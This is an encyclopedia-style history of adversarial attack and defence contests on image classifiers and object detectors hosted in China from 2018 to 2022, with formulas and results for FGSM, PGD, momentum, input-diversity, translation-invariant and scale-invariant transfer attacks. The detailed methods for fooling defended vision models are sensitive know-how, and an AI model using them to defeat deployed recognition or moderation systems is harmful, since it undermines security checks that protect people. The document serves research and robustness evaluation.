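# Adversarial attack and defence competitions hosted by Chinese companies and conferences, 2018 to 2022

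## Adversarial examples and the contests held in China

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person still sees the same thing. An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each possible class, and small, well-chosen changes to the pixels can give a wrong class the highest score. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to this weakness of deep neural networks in 2014. Between 2018 and 2022, the hacking contest GeekPwn, Tsinghua University, and the companies Alibaba and RealAI ran public contests in which teams competed to build such inputs or to build models that withstand them.

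### What an attacker may change and know

Most contest rules limit how much an attacker can change an image. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of three colour channels, so under a budget of 8 a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 8/255. This is an L∞ bound, which limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, so an attacker may shift every pixel in the picture by the full 8.

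Some contests allowed unrestricted attacks, which have no fixed limit on how much they change an image and must only keep its meaning for a human viewer. An adversarial patch is a visible patterned area that an attacker places in a scene or on an object to mislead a model.

A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives an image any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is much harder. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target model mislabels or, in a targeted attack, labels as the chosen class.

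Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the target model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the model's output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, distinguish black-box attackers who can send the target test images and see its outputs from those who can't see any outputs. Even the second group can attempt a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a known model, called a surrogate, and relies on them to fool the unknown one. Kurakin and colleagues report that between a few per cent and almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data. Attackers can improve their odds by using several surrogates, since an image that fools all of them is more likely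 to fool the target too.

### Two gradient attacks and the usual defence

When developers train a network, they hold the pictures fixed and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

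$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, treated as a list of pixel values, $x^{adv}$ is the adversarial image, $y$ is the true label, and $J$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero), and $\varepsilon$ is the budget.

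Under an L∞ bound, the right choice is to keep the sign of each gradient component and discard its size. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, with slope $g_i$ for pixel value $i$, then changing each value by $\delta_i$ would raise the loss by $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. Each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, so the loss rises most when every change has size ε and the same sign as its slope, for a total gain of $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for the networks in these contests, has 268,203 pixel values, so many tiny contributions add up.

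Real networks are not straight-line functions, and over a distance of ε the approximation can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The starting point $x_0$ is the clean image plus a random offset $u$ within the budget. The subscript $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, normally smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ moves any pixel value that differs from its original in $x$ by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for that label falls. Without the random start, the procedure is the older basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues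 find the name PGD confusing because the older attack projects in the same way, but the name is still used. Forty steps of PGD need forty gradient calculations, while FGSM needs only one, and this difference matters a great deal in a contest with a time limit.

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and train it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, call it arguably the most effective approach, and their contest used only adversarially trained models as targets. A model trained this way may still learn to resist only the attack used in training, or only changes of the permitted size and kind. Its gradients may also become useless to an attacker while the boundaries between its classes hardly move, a problem known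 as gradient masking. A white-box attack that relies on the model's gradients then fails, but a transfer attack, which uses gradients from a surrogate model, can still succeed.

### The format inherited from NIPS 2017

GeekPwn's 2018 contest and Alibaba's 2019 contest kept the three tracks of a competition that the Google Brain research group organised for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin and colleagues report that teams submitted programs for non-targeted attack, targeted attack or defence. The organisers ran every attack on a secret set of 5,000 images and then ran every defence on the results, so each program was tested against programs its makers had never seen. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on how much each pixel could change, gave that limit to the attack program, and trimmed any change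 that exceeded it. A program had 500 seconds to process each batch. A non-targeted attack earned a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images, a targeted attack earned a point each time a defence returned the chosen label, and a defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly. Each program's final score was its share of the points it could have earned.

The defence score is an average over the attacks that other teams submitted. The winning defence of 2017 labelled 95.3% of all adversarial images correctly, but only 11.8% of those from the attack that was most effective against it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. The average also pooled 91 non-targeted attacks with 65 targeted ones, which were much weaker. The best non-targeted attack fooled defences 78% of the time, and the best targeted attack 40%. Kurakin and colleagues took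 the 95% as a sign that practical systems might reach a reasonable level of robustness against black-box attacks. That seems generous, because a real attacker can choose the strongest attack available.

A team from TSAIL, a machine-learning group at Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its momentum attack adds the gradients of earlier steps to the current one, which makes its adversarial examples transfer better to other models. Its guided denoiser, a neural network, predicts the perturbation and subtracts it from the image before classification. The team trained the denoiser by comparing the features that the classifier's upper layers compute from the cleaned and original images, rather than comparing pixels, as is usual for denoisers.

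Cihang Xie and colleagues took second place in defence with random resizing. Their program scaled each image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, filling the rest with zeros. A 310-pixel image fits into that frame in 484 positions, so an attacker cannot know in advance where each pixel will appear in the classifier's input. The program averaged the predictions over 30 random versions of each image. Adding this method to an adversarially trained model raised the score from 0.773 to 0.924 without further training.

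Several leading teams also published their code. Kurakin and colleagues link to the code of Xie's team and of Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks. In *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, Akiba points to the code of his own team, which came fourth. Entrants in 2018 therefore had working attacks and defences to start from.

### The hosts and their aims

GeekPwn is a hacking contest centred on smart devices. In 2018 it added the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), with an online contest that opened in May and a live round on stage in Shanghai on 24 October. The prizes totalled $100,000, whereas the original competition had no monetary prizes, according to NeurIPS (2017). GeekPwn (2018) said in its press release that the competition was meant to speed up research on adversarial attacks and find weaknesses in advance, and pointed to face recognition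 in phones, airport security checks and door locks.

CAAD had a Chinese host but also involved researchers from elsewhere. GeekPwn credits the contest's launch to Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. All three had spoken at the NIPS session on the original competition. *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017) sets out the programme. CAAD's entrants came from Facebook and Johns Hopkins University as well as from Tsinghua, Tencent and Alibaba.

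Alibaba's contests came out of its security department. In its proposal for a challenge at the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2019), the company promised practitioners a venue "to explore the security of the AI models" and described the challenge as the first to use images from online shopping. Of the three named organisers, Yuan He worked on Alibaba's content moderation system and Hui Xue led a team of more than 50 engineers and scientists building AI for the security department. The proposal does not state a commercial motive, but a plausible one is defending against people who upload forbidden images and want a classifier to mislabel them. The third organiser, Yiting Wang, headed Tianchi, Alibaba Cloud's competition platform, which by then had hosted more than 100 contests and claimed 250,000 participants from 93 countries and regions. IJCAI gave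 the challenge an afternoon session at the conference in Macao.

Alibaba later gathered its contests into a series, the Security AI Challenger Program. The fourth phase, held jointly with Tsinghua as part of the 2020 Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM), targeted object detectors, which are models that draw a labelled box around each object in a picture. *Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020) describes one entry. *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020) contains the code for that entry and reproduces the Chinese announcement, which gives the contest's aim as exposing the weaknesses of detectors and warning people who work on them. The announcement also claims that this was the world's first contest against several detectors to combine white-box and black-box targets. *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020) describes the rules and the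 winning method.

Two more contests in the series accompanied the 2021 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Researchers kept proposing defences that stronger attacks soon broke, and Dong and colleagues blamed incomplete or incorrect testing for slowing progress. TSAIL and Alibaba Security therefore asked entrants for white-box attacks that would find the worst-case robustness of existing defences, which the NIPS 2017 ranking had not measured. The other contest used ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) argued that real attackers need not keep within a perturbation budget, and that large, visible changes pose more of a threat.

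RealAI first appears in the records in the 2021 reports, where Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu, the head of the TSAIL team, list it alongside Tsinghua as their affiliation. In 2022 RealAI co-hosted a contest with Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the Zhongguancun Laboratory and the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* that the contest aimed to accelerate research on AI security. Much of this history involves a small group of people who entered contests and later organised them. Dong, for example, was on the winning team at NIPS 2017, competed in CAAD 2018, helped to organise both CVPR contests and is the first author of the 2022 report.

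### The contests of 2018 to 2022

| Contest, year and event | Host | Task | Attacker's access | Scoring | Reported entrants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAD 2018, GeekPwn 2018 | GeekPwn | Non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defence on images | Black-box | Wrong or chosen labels from unknown classifiers; correct labels for defences | Nearly 100 teams | GeekPwn |
| Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge, 2019, IJCAI-19 | Alibaba | The same three tasks on product photographs in 110 categories | Alibaba's own models as targets; 110,000 images released | Wrong or chosen labels for attacks; correct labels for defences | — | IJCAI |
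| Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection, 2020, CIKM AnalytiCup (phase 4 of the Challenger Program) | Alibaba and Tsinghua | Hide objects from four detectors with at most 10 patches covering under 2% of the pixels | White-box for two detectors, black-box for two | Share of detected boxes removed, multiplied by a bonus for changing fewer pixels | 1,701 teams | Liu and colleagues |
| Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models, 2021, CVPR (Challenger Program) | TSAIL and Alibaba Security | Non-targeted attack on adversarially trained classifiers | White-box, with a cap on gradient calculations | Average error rate of 15 models | Over 1,600 teams | Dong and colleagues |
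| Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet, 2021, CVPR (Challenger Program) | Alibaba and Tsinghua | Non-targeted attack with no perturbation budget | Black-box | Success rate multiplied by two automatic measures of image quality; human ratings in the final | About 100 teams | Chen and colleagues |
| Artificial Intelligence Security Competition, 2022, Zhongguancun International Frontier Technology Innovation Competition | Zhongguancun Laboratory, the industrial emergency response team, Tsinghua's AI institute and RealAI | Three tracks: deepfakes, autonomous driving and face recognition | Varies by track | Separate rules for each track | — | Dong and colleagues |

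The entrant counts in different rows do not measure the same thing. The white-box contest of 2021 drew more than 1,600 teams but just over 2,500 submissions, about one and a half per team, and Dong and colleagues report about 100 high-quality attacks among them. Chen and colleagues report 3,007 submissions from around 100 teams, about thirty each, for the unrestricted contest, which ran on the same platform that year. Most likely, the white-box count includes every team that signed up or tried a single upload, while the unrestricted count covers only teams that kept working at the problem. If so, each contest had about as many serious teams as CAAD, and the count of 1,701 teams for 2020 probably overstates serious participation to a similar degree.

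## Gradient methods that make attacks transfer

Most of these contests included black-box targets, so entrants depended on transfer attacks. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published several changes to the gradient step that make attacks much more likely to transfer. The team that won Alibaba's unrestricted contest in 2021 combined three of these changes in a single update, along with an ensemble of surrogate models.

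### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

Repeated gradient steps fool the surrogate more reliably than a single step, but the resulting images often transfer worse. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16. They computed attacks on the classifier Inception v3 and tested the images on other networks. One step of FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of the images, and ten steps of the basic iterative method fooled it on all of them. The single step did better on Inception v4, a related network that the attack had not used, fooling it on 28.2% of the images compared with 22.8% for the ten steps. On ResNet-152, which has a different design, the figures were 25.3% and 16.2%.

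Adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same photographs draw similar boundaries between classes. But the boundaries are not identical, and near a given photograph one network may mislabel a small pocket of inputs that other networks label correctly. An iterative attack follows the surrogate's gradient at every step and can easily end up in such a pocket. Dong and colleagues describe the resulting image as overfitting the surrogate, much as a network can overfit its training data. FGSM, by contrast, takes a single large step and fits even the surrogate poorly.

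*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) extends the comparison between making an adversarial image and training a network. The image's pixels correspond to the network's weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the unknown target to the test data. Just as developers can make a network generalise better by improving the optimisation algorithm or adding data, an attacker can make an image transfer better by improving the steps that update it or attacking more surrogate networks.

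Attackers do not need to train the extra networks separately. If an alteration to a picture hardly changes the surrogate's loss, applying it before feeding the picture to the surrogate in effect creates a slightly different network. Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation.

### Averaging the scores of several surrogates

Attacking several surrogates together helps an image avoid the pockets peculiar to any one of them. Yanpei Liu and colleagues had already done this by averaging the probabilities that the networks assign to each class. Dong and colleagues average the logits instead. These are the raw scores that a network computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities adding up to 1:

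$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad J(x, y) = -\log\big(\mathrm{softmax}(l(x))_y\big)$$

Here $l_k(x)$ is the list of logits from surrogate $k$, and the weights $w_k$ sum to 1. The attacker treats the average as the output of one large network and follows the gradient of its loss.

They argue for averaging logits on the grounds that logits keep fine detail about each network's output. A small calculation suggests another reason. Suppose that two networks score three classes, with the correct class first, and that one returns (0, 4, 0) and the other (0, 0, 4). Both are wrong, but in different ways. If the attacker averages the two losses, the loss is 4.04, the same as if both networks had returned (0, 4, 0). If the attacker averages the logits instead, the result is (0, 2, 2) and the loss is only 2.76, whereas two networks that agreed on (0, 4, 0) would still give 4.04. Averaging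 logits therefore favours attacks that push all the surrogates towards the same mistake, which is plausibly more likely to occur in another network too.

Dong and colleagues compared the methods by holding out each of four networks in turn and attacking the other three. With the momentum attack, images made by averaging logits fooled the held-out network 69.6% to 87.9% of the time. That was 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points better than averaging probabilities and 4.4 to 8.7 points better than averaging losses. Attacking three networks instead of one made a bigger difference than the choice of what to average. Images computed on three networks fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% to 69.8% for images computed on any one of the three.

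Which of the two older methods works better may depend on the task. FatFingers, which came third in targeted attack at NIPS 2017, reports in Kurakin and colleagues that averaging losses was more effective than averaging probabilities.

Each surrogate network adds a gradient calculation to every step of an attack. TSAIL's winning non-targeted attack in 2017 used eight networks and ten steps, or 80 gradient calculations per image, and typically took 423 of the 500 seconds allowed for each batch. Sangxia Huang, the runner-up, saved time by dropping undefended networks from the later steps, since the attack had usually fooled them within three or four steps.

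### Momentum

The momentum iterative method (MI) replaces the current gradient with a running total of all the gradients so far:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total $g$ starts at zero. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and dividing by it keeps a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. At 0 the method is the basic iterative method, and at 1 it adds up all past gradients equally. If the attacker sets the step size $\alpha$ to the budget divided by the number of steps, the change to the image cannot exceed the budget, so no projection is needed.

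In an example with a two-pixel picture, one value per pixel and a decay factor of 1, the first normalised gradient is (0.7, −0.3), so the attack raises the first value and lowers the second. The next gradient is (0.9, 0.1). A plain iterative attack would now raise both values, returning the second to where it began. With momentum, the total is (1.6, −0.2), so the attack lowers the second value again. If the third gradient were (0.7, 0.3), the total would become (2.3, 0.1) and the attack would start raising the second value. With a decay factor below one third, it would have done so at the second step.

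Dong and colleagues argue that steadier update directions move the image past regions where an ordinary iterative attack gets stuck. They found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also offer a simpler explanation, which the example illustrates. When the updates don't reverse, more pixels move far from their starting values, so the overall perturbation is larger even though the limit on each pixel is the same. The measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

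Momentum raised the success rate of attacks crafted on Inception v3 from 22.8% to 48.8% against Inception v4, and from 16.2% to 35.6% against ResNet-152. Transfer stayed high as the number of steps grew from one to ten, whereas it gradually fell for the basic iterative method. Success against unseen networks peaked at a decay factor of about 1. Momentum needs no extra gradient calculations, only enough memory to store the running total.

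Defended targets remained difficult to attack. Several targets had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, momentum raised the success rate against the strongest of these, a version of Inception-ResNet v2, from 4.1% to only 7.8%. With six surrogates and 20 steps, momentum raised the rate from 9.9% to 23.3%.

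Targeted attacks barely transferred. For the targeted track, the TSAIL team attacked several commonly used networks directly, presumably because defenders were likely to build on them. It also replaced the sign function with rounding to a whole number from −2 to 2, so that each update could leave a pixel unchanged or change it by twice the usual amount.

### Random resizing and padding

The random resizing that Cihang Xie's team used as a defence in 2017 can also help an attacker. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, apply a random transformation before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the picture:

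$$D(x; p) = \begin{cases} \text{a randomly resized and padded copy of } x & \text{with probability } p \\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(D(x_t; p), y)\big)\Big)$$

With probability $p$, the input diversity method (DI) enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels and places it at a random position in a 330-pixel frame of zeros. Both operations are differentiable, so the attack can trace the gradient back to the original pixels and apply the step there.

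Xie and colleagues compare it to data augmentation, in which developers crop or rotate training images to stop a network overfitting. They also tried rotating and flipping the images, but resizing and padding transferred best. Raising $p$ improves transfer but somewhat lowers success on the surrogates. They set $p$ to 0.5 in most experiments.

With a budget of 15 and Inception v3 as the surrogate, DI raised the success rate against Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding DI to momentum raised the rate from 36.6% to 63.9%, so the two methods complement each other. Against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, the combination reached only 7.0% with the same single surrogate. With six surrogates it reached 39.4%, compared with 15.8% for momentum alone. Adding DI lowered success on the surrogates themselves by up to 7.5 points. Each step still takes one gradient calculation per surrogate,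 on an image with at most 22% more pixels.

Xie and colleagues also compared their attack with TSAIL's winning method on six targets from NIPS 2017: the top three defences and three of the organisers' baseline models. Their attack had an average success rate of 73.0%, against 66.4% for TSAIL's method. The gain was larger on the three defences alone, where the average rose from about 36% to 51%. Success fell slightly on the three baseline models, all of which were also surrogates.

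The gain varied widely between defences. The attack's success rate rose by 24 points, to 69.8%, against Xie's own random resizing. The attack had an advantage there because it used the same kind of transformation and the network behind the defence was among the surrogates. The success rate rose by 18 points against the third-placed defence, which combined JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, but only from 14.9% to 20.0% against TSAIL's denoiser.

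*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that DI can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, and that resizing causes most of the harm. The paper's version of DI shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size, whereas Xie and colleagues enlarged it slightly.

### Smoothing the gradient

Some members of the TSAIL team then tried to break the defences that had resisted transfer attacks, including their own denoiser. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, compared maps of the image regions that most influenced each network's prediction. The maps of normally trained networks resembled one another, while those of defended models differed from them. A perturbation fitted to the surrogate's important regions may therefore do little to a defended model. The translation-invariant method (TI)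 seeks a perturbation that still works when the whole picture moves a few pixels:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(S_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\big), \qquad \lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The operation $S_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels along one axis and $j$ along the other, where $i$ and $j$ each range from $-k$ to $k$. The weights $w_{ij}$ are smaller for larger shifts. A maximum shift of 7 pixels gives 15 × 15 = 225 shifted copies, and computing 225 gradients at every step would be far too slow for most contests.

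One gradient is enough if the attacker accepts an approximation. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shifted copy, expressed in terms of the original pixels, is the gradient computed at the shifted copy and then moved back by the same amount. Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient computed at the shifted copy is nearly the same as the gradient at the original picture. Every term in the sum then contains the same gradient map, moved by a different amount:

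$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, S_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J(S_{ij}(x), y)\big) \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, S_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big) \;=\; W * \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

On the left, $\nabla_x J(S_{ij}(x), y)$ is the gradient taken at the shifted picture. Adding up weighted, shifted copies of one map is called a convolution, written $*$, and the kernel $W$ is a small grid of the weights. The convolution replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. If three adjacent values in a row are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the kernel weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value becomes 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.1. Its sign flips, so the pixel now moves the same way as its neighbours.

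Dong and colleagues assume that a picture's gradient map stays nearly the same when the picture shifts by a few pixels. They justify this by the approximate translation invariance of image classifiers, which recognise an object wherever it appears. As a check, they shifted 1,000 pictures by up to 10 pixels and found that the loss hardly changed. But perfect invariance of the loss would contradict the assumption about gradients. Suppose a large gradient value sits on a dog's ear at column 100, and the picture moves three columns to the right. In a perfectly invariant network, the large value would follow the ear to column 103. Moving the map back would return it to column 100, so averaging over all the shifts would give the original gradient with no smoothing. Smoothing occurs only if the large value stays at column 100 when the ear moves, so that moving the map back puts it at column 97.

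The main evidence for TI is therefore its results. A simpler explanation is that smoothing removes fine detail specific to the surrogate model and leaves broader patterns that denoising and compression are less likely to remove.

With four normally trained surrogates and a budget of 16, smoothing raised the average success rate over eight defences from 21% to 36% for FGSM, from 46% to 73% for momentum and from 62% to 82% for DI. Against TSAIL's own denoiser, it raised DI's success rate from 57.7% to 82.6%. The gain was small where DI already did well, such as against JPEG compression, where its success rate rose only from 82.5% to 83.4%.

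Kernels that gave less weight to larger shifts worked better than a uniform average, and Dong and colleagues chose a Gaussian kernel. Success rates rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15 and then levelled off. Against normally trained networks, where they used a 7 by 7 kernel, adding smoothing to momentum or DI often raised success rates by only a few points and sometimes lowered them slightly. Smoothing adds one small convolution to each step.

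Much of smoothing's effect also seems to come from the sign function. Dong and colleagues repeated the tests with an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. L2 attacks scale the whole gradient, so weak components stay weak, whereas the sign function gives every pixel a full step however small its gradient. For the one-step attack on four surrogates, smoothing improved the average by about 1 point under the L2 budget, compared with 15 points under the L∞ budget. It still improved iterative L2 attacks by more than 10 points.

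### Nesterov steps and dimmed copies

Lin and colleagues add two more changes, which together form the SI-NI method. The first adapts an optimisation technique that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Before computing a gradient, the attack jumps ahead in the direction of the running total:

$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha \mu\, g_t$$

It then computes the gradient at this point and otherwise proceeds as in MI. This is meant to correct the direction early if the accumulated gradients are about to move the image too far. In the two-pixel example, with a step size of 1.6, the first jump would be (1.12, −0.48).

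On a real picture, the formula as written would produce a negligible Nesterov jump. The absolute values of the normalised gradient sum to 1 across 268,203 pixel values, so even after ten steps the average jump would be less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level. A working program presumably divides by the mean absolute gradient instead of the sum, which makes the jump large enough to matter. This change doesn't affect MI, which uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient.

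The other change averages gradients over rescaled copies of the picture. "Scale" here refers to pixel values, not to width and height:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J\big(x / 2^i,\, y\big)$$

With $m = 5$, the attack uses the picture at full, half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth strength. Lin and colleagues call this the scale-invariant method because they found that the loss stayed nearly constant when they multiplied pixel values by factors from 0.1 to 1.3. The faintest copy, at a factor of 0.0625, is outside the range they tested.

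Combined with TI and DI, the SI-NI method fooled adversarially trained models 93.5% of the time on average. It also needs the most computation of these changes for a single surrogate, since its five copies require five gradient calculations at every step. It therefore uses five times as much computation as TI or DI when they are compared at an equal number of steps.

### The combined update

AdvRandom, the team that won the 2021 unrestricted contest, combined TI, DI and MI. In the notation used above, the update that Chen and colleagues report is:

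$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{W * \nabla_x J\big(D(x_t; p), y\big)}{\big\lVert W * \nabla_x J\big(D(x_t; p), y\big) \big\rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

At each step, the program resizes and pads the current image with probability $p$, passes it through the ensemble of surrogates and computes the gradient with respect to the original pixels. It smooths that gradient with the kernel, normalises it and adds it to the running total. Finally, it moves every pixel one step in the direction of the total's sign and clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget.

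Setting $\mu$ to 0 removes momentum, setting $p$ to 0 removes the random resizing, and using a single-pixel kernel removes the smoothing. Removing all three leaves the basic iterative method. The full update needs no more gradient calculations than that method, which helps to explain its appeal in a contest.

### The order of publication

| Component | First public description | Timing relative to contests |
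|---|---|---|
| Ensembles with averaged probabilities | Yanpei Liu and colleagues, at a conference in 2017 | Before NIPS 2017 |
| MI and averaged logits | Dong and colleagues, October 2017 | TSAIL used both at NIPS 2017, which closed on 1 October |
| DI | Xie and colleagues, March 2018 | After NIPS 2017, two months before CAAD 2018 opened |
| TI | Dong and colleagues, April 2019 | After CAAD 2018, four months before the IJCAI-19 session |
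| SI-NI | Lin and colleagues, August 2019 | The month of the IJCAI-19 session |

None of these components first appeared in a contest held in China, although a CAAD entrant also experimented with smoothed gradients. The NIPS 2017 competition was the first public trial of momentum with averaged logits, and DI, TI and SI-NI were later tested against its leading defences.

Huang's non-targeted attack, also from the competition, was similar to DI. It averaged gradients over several random distortions of the picture, such as small changes of scale or perspective. Huang writes in Kurakin and colleagues' report that he knew of no earlier description of this technique for attacks on image classifiers. He left the distortions out of his targeted attack because they sharply reduced its success even on the surrogates.

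These ideas also came from outside the contest. Dong (2021) writes in his Tsinghua doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning*, that the momentum method of classical optimisation inspired MI, and that MI and TI appeared at CVPR in 2018 and 2019. All three parts of AdvRandom's update were therefore public about two years before the team won with them.

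## GeekPwn's contests: generators trained in advance and smoothed gradients

Entrants to CAAD 2018 could build on attacks and code published after NIPS 2017, but GeekPwn changed the perturbation budget and the time limit, so copying the winning attack from 2017 was no longer enough to win.

### Twice the budget and a fifth of the time

Registration ran from 10 May to 31 August, according to TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018* (2018), an article that GeekPwn sponsored. *CAAD 2018*, by the team that won both attack tracks (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), gives the detailed rules. The budget was always 32, compared with 4 to 16 in 2017, so an attack could shift each pixel value by up to an eighth of the full range in either direction. Entrants knew the budget while they were developing their programs.

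The time limit, however, fell from five seconds per image under the 2017 rules to one, with 1,000 images to process in 1,000 seconds. The organisers partly offset this by replacing the Nvidia K80 graphics card with the faster P100. Sharma and colleagues could still run TSAIL's momentum attack on eight surrogates if they cut the number of steps from ten to seven, which reduced the gradient calculations per image from 80 to 56. The newer card therefore made up for most of the lost time. Targeted attacks suffered more, because the momentum attack now had time for at most ten steps instead of 20.

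The seven-step momentum attack placed seventh in a development round, a trial run before the final scoring. The team had no time for more steps or more surrogates, so it looked for an attack that needed less computation during the contest.

### A network that produces the perturbation

A gradient attack has to be computed from scratch for every picture. In 2017 Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer proposed doing most of the computation in advance by training an adversarial transformation network (ATN), a neural network that takes in a clean picture and returns an adversarial one. Training such a generator is slow, but it can then process any number of pictures quickly.

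Akiba's team from the company Preferred Networks had built a large generator of this kind for NIPS 2017, where it entered under the name iwiwi. In the notation used above, the training objective that Kurakin and colleagues report is:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{x} \sum_{m=1}^{8} J_m\big(x + a(x;\theta),\, y\big), \qquad |a(x;\theta)_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

Here $a(x;\theta)$ is the perturbation that the generator computes for picture $x$, $\theta$ is the generator's weights, and $J_m$ is the loss of classifier $m$. In each training round, the generator perturbs some pictures and the eight classifiers, whose weights stay fixed, score the results. The program then traces the gradient of the loss back through the classifiers to the pixels, then into the generator, and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the loss. PGD uses the same kind of gradient to change the pixels of one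 picture, whereas this training changes the weights that will produce perturbations for all later pictures.

The generator had 13 outputs, one for each whole-number budget from 4 to 16. It received the picture and what the team called a gradient hint, the picture's gradient on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. That model was the strongest publicly available defended model at the time. Akiba reports that the team trained the generator on 128 GPUs.

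Sharma and colleagues write that a trained generator runs faster than even single-step FGSM. That can't be true of iwiwi's generator, which needs a classifier's gradient before it can start. In the 2017 timings, iwiwi's program typically took 76 seconds for 100 images, compared with 17 for the organisers' FGSM program. But 0.76 seconds per image on the old graphics card was within the limit GeekPwn set a year later.

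Sharma and colleagues don't say where their generator came from, but it was almost certainly iwiwi's. They describe iwiwi's network in detail, their generator made the same peculiar mistakes, and they lacked the resources to train another one for the targeted track. They didn't need to train one for the non-targeted track because iwiwi had published the trained weights in *nips17 adversarial attack*.

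The generator's largest output was for a budget of 16, half of what GeekPwn allowed. The team simply doubled it:

$$x^{adv} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\big(x + 2\,a_{16}(x)\big)$$

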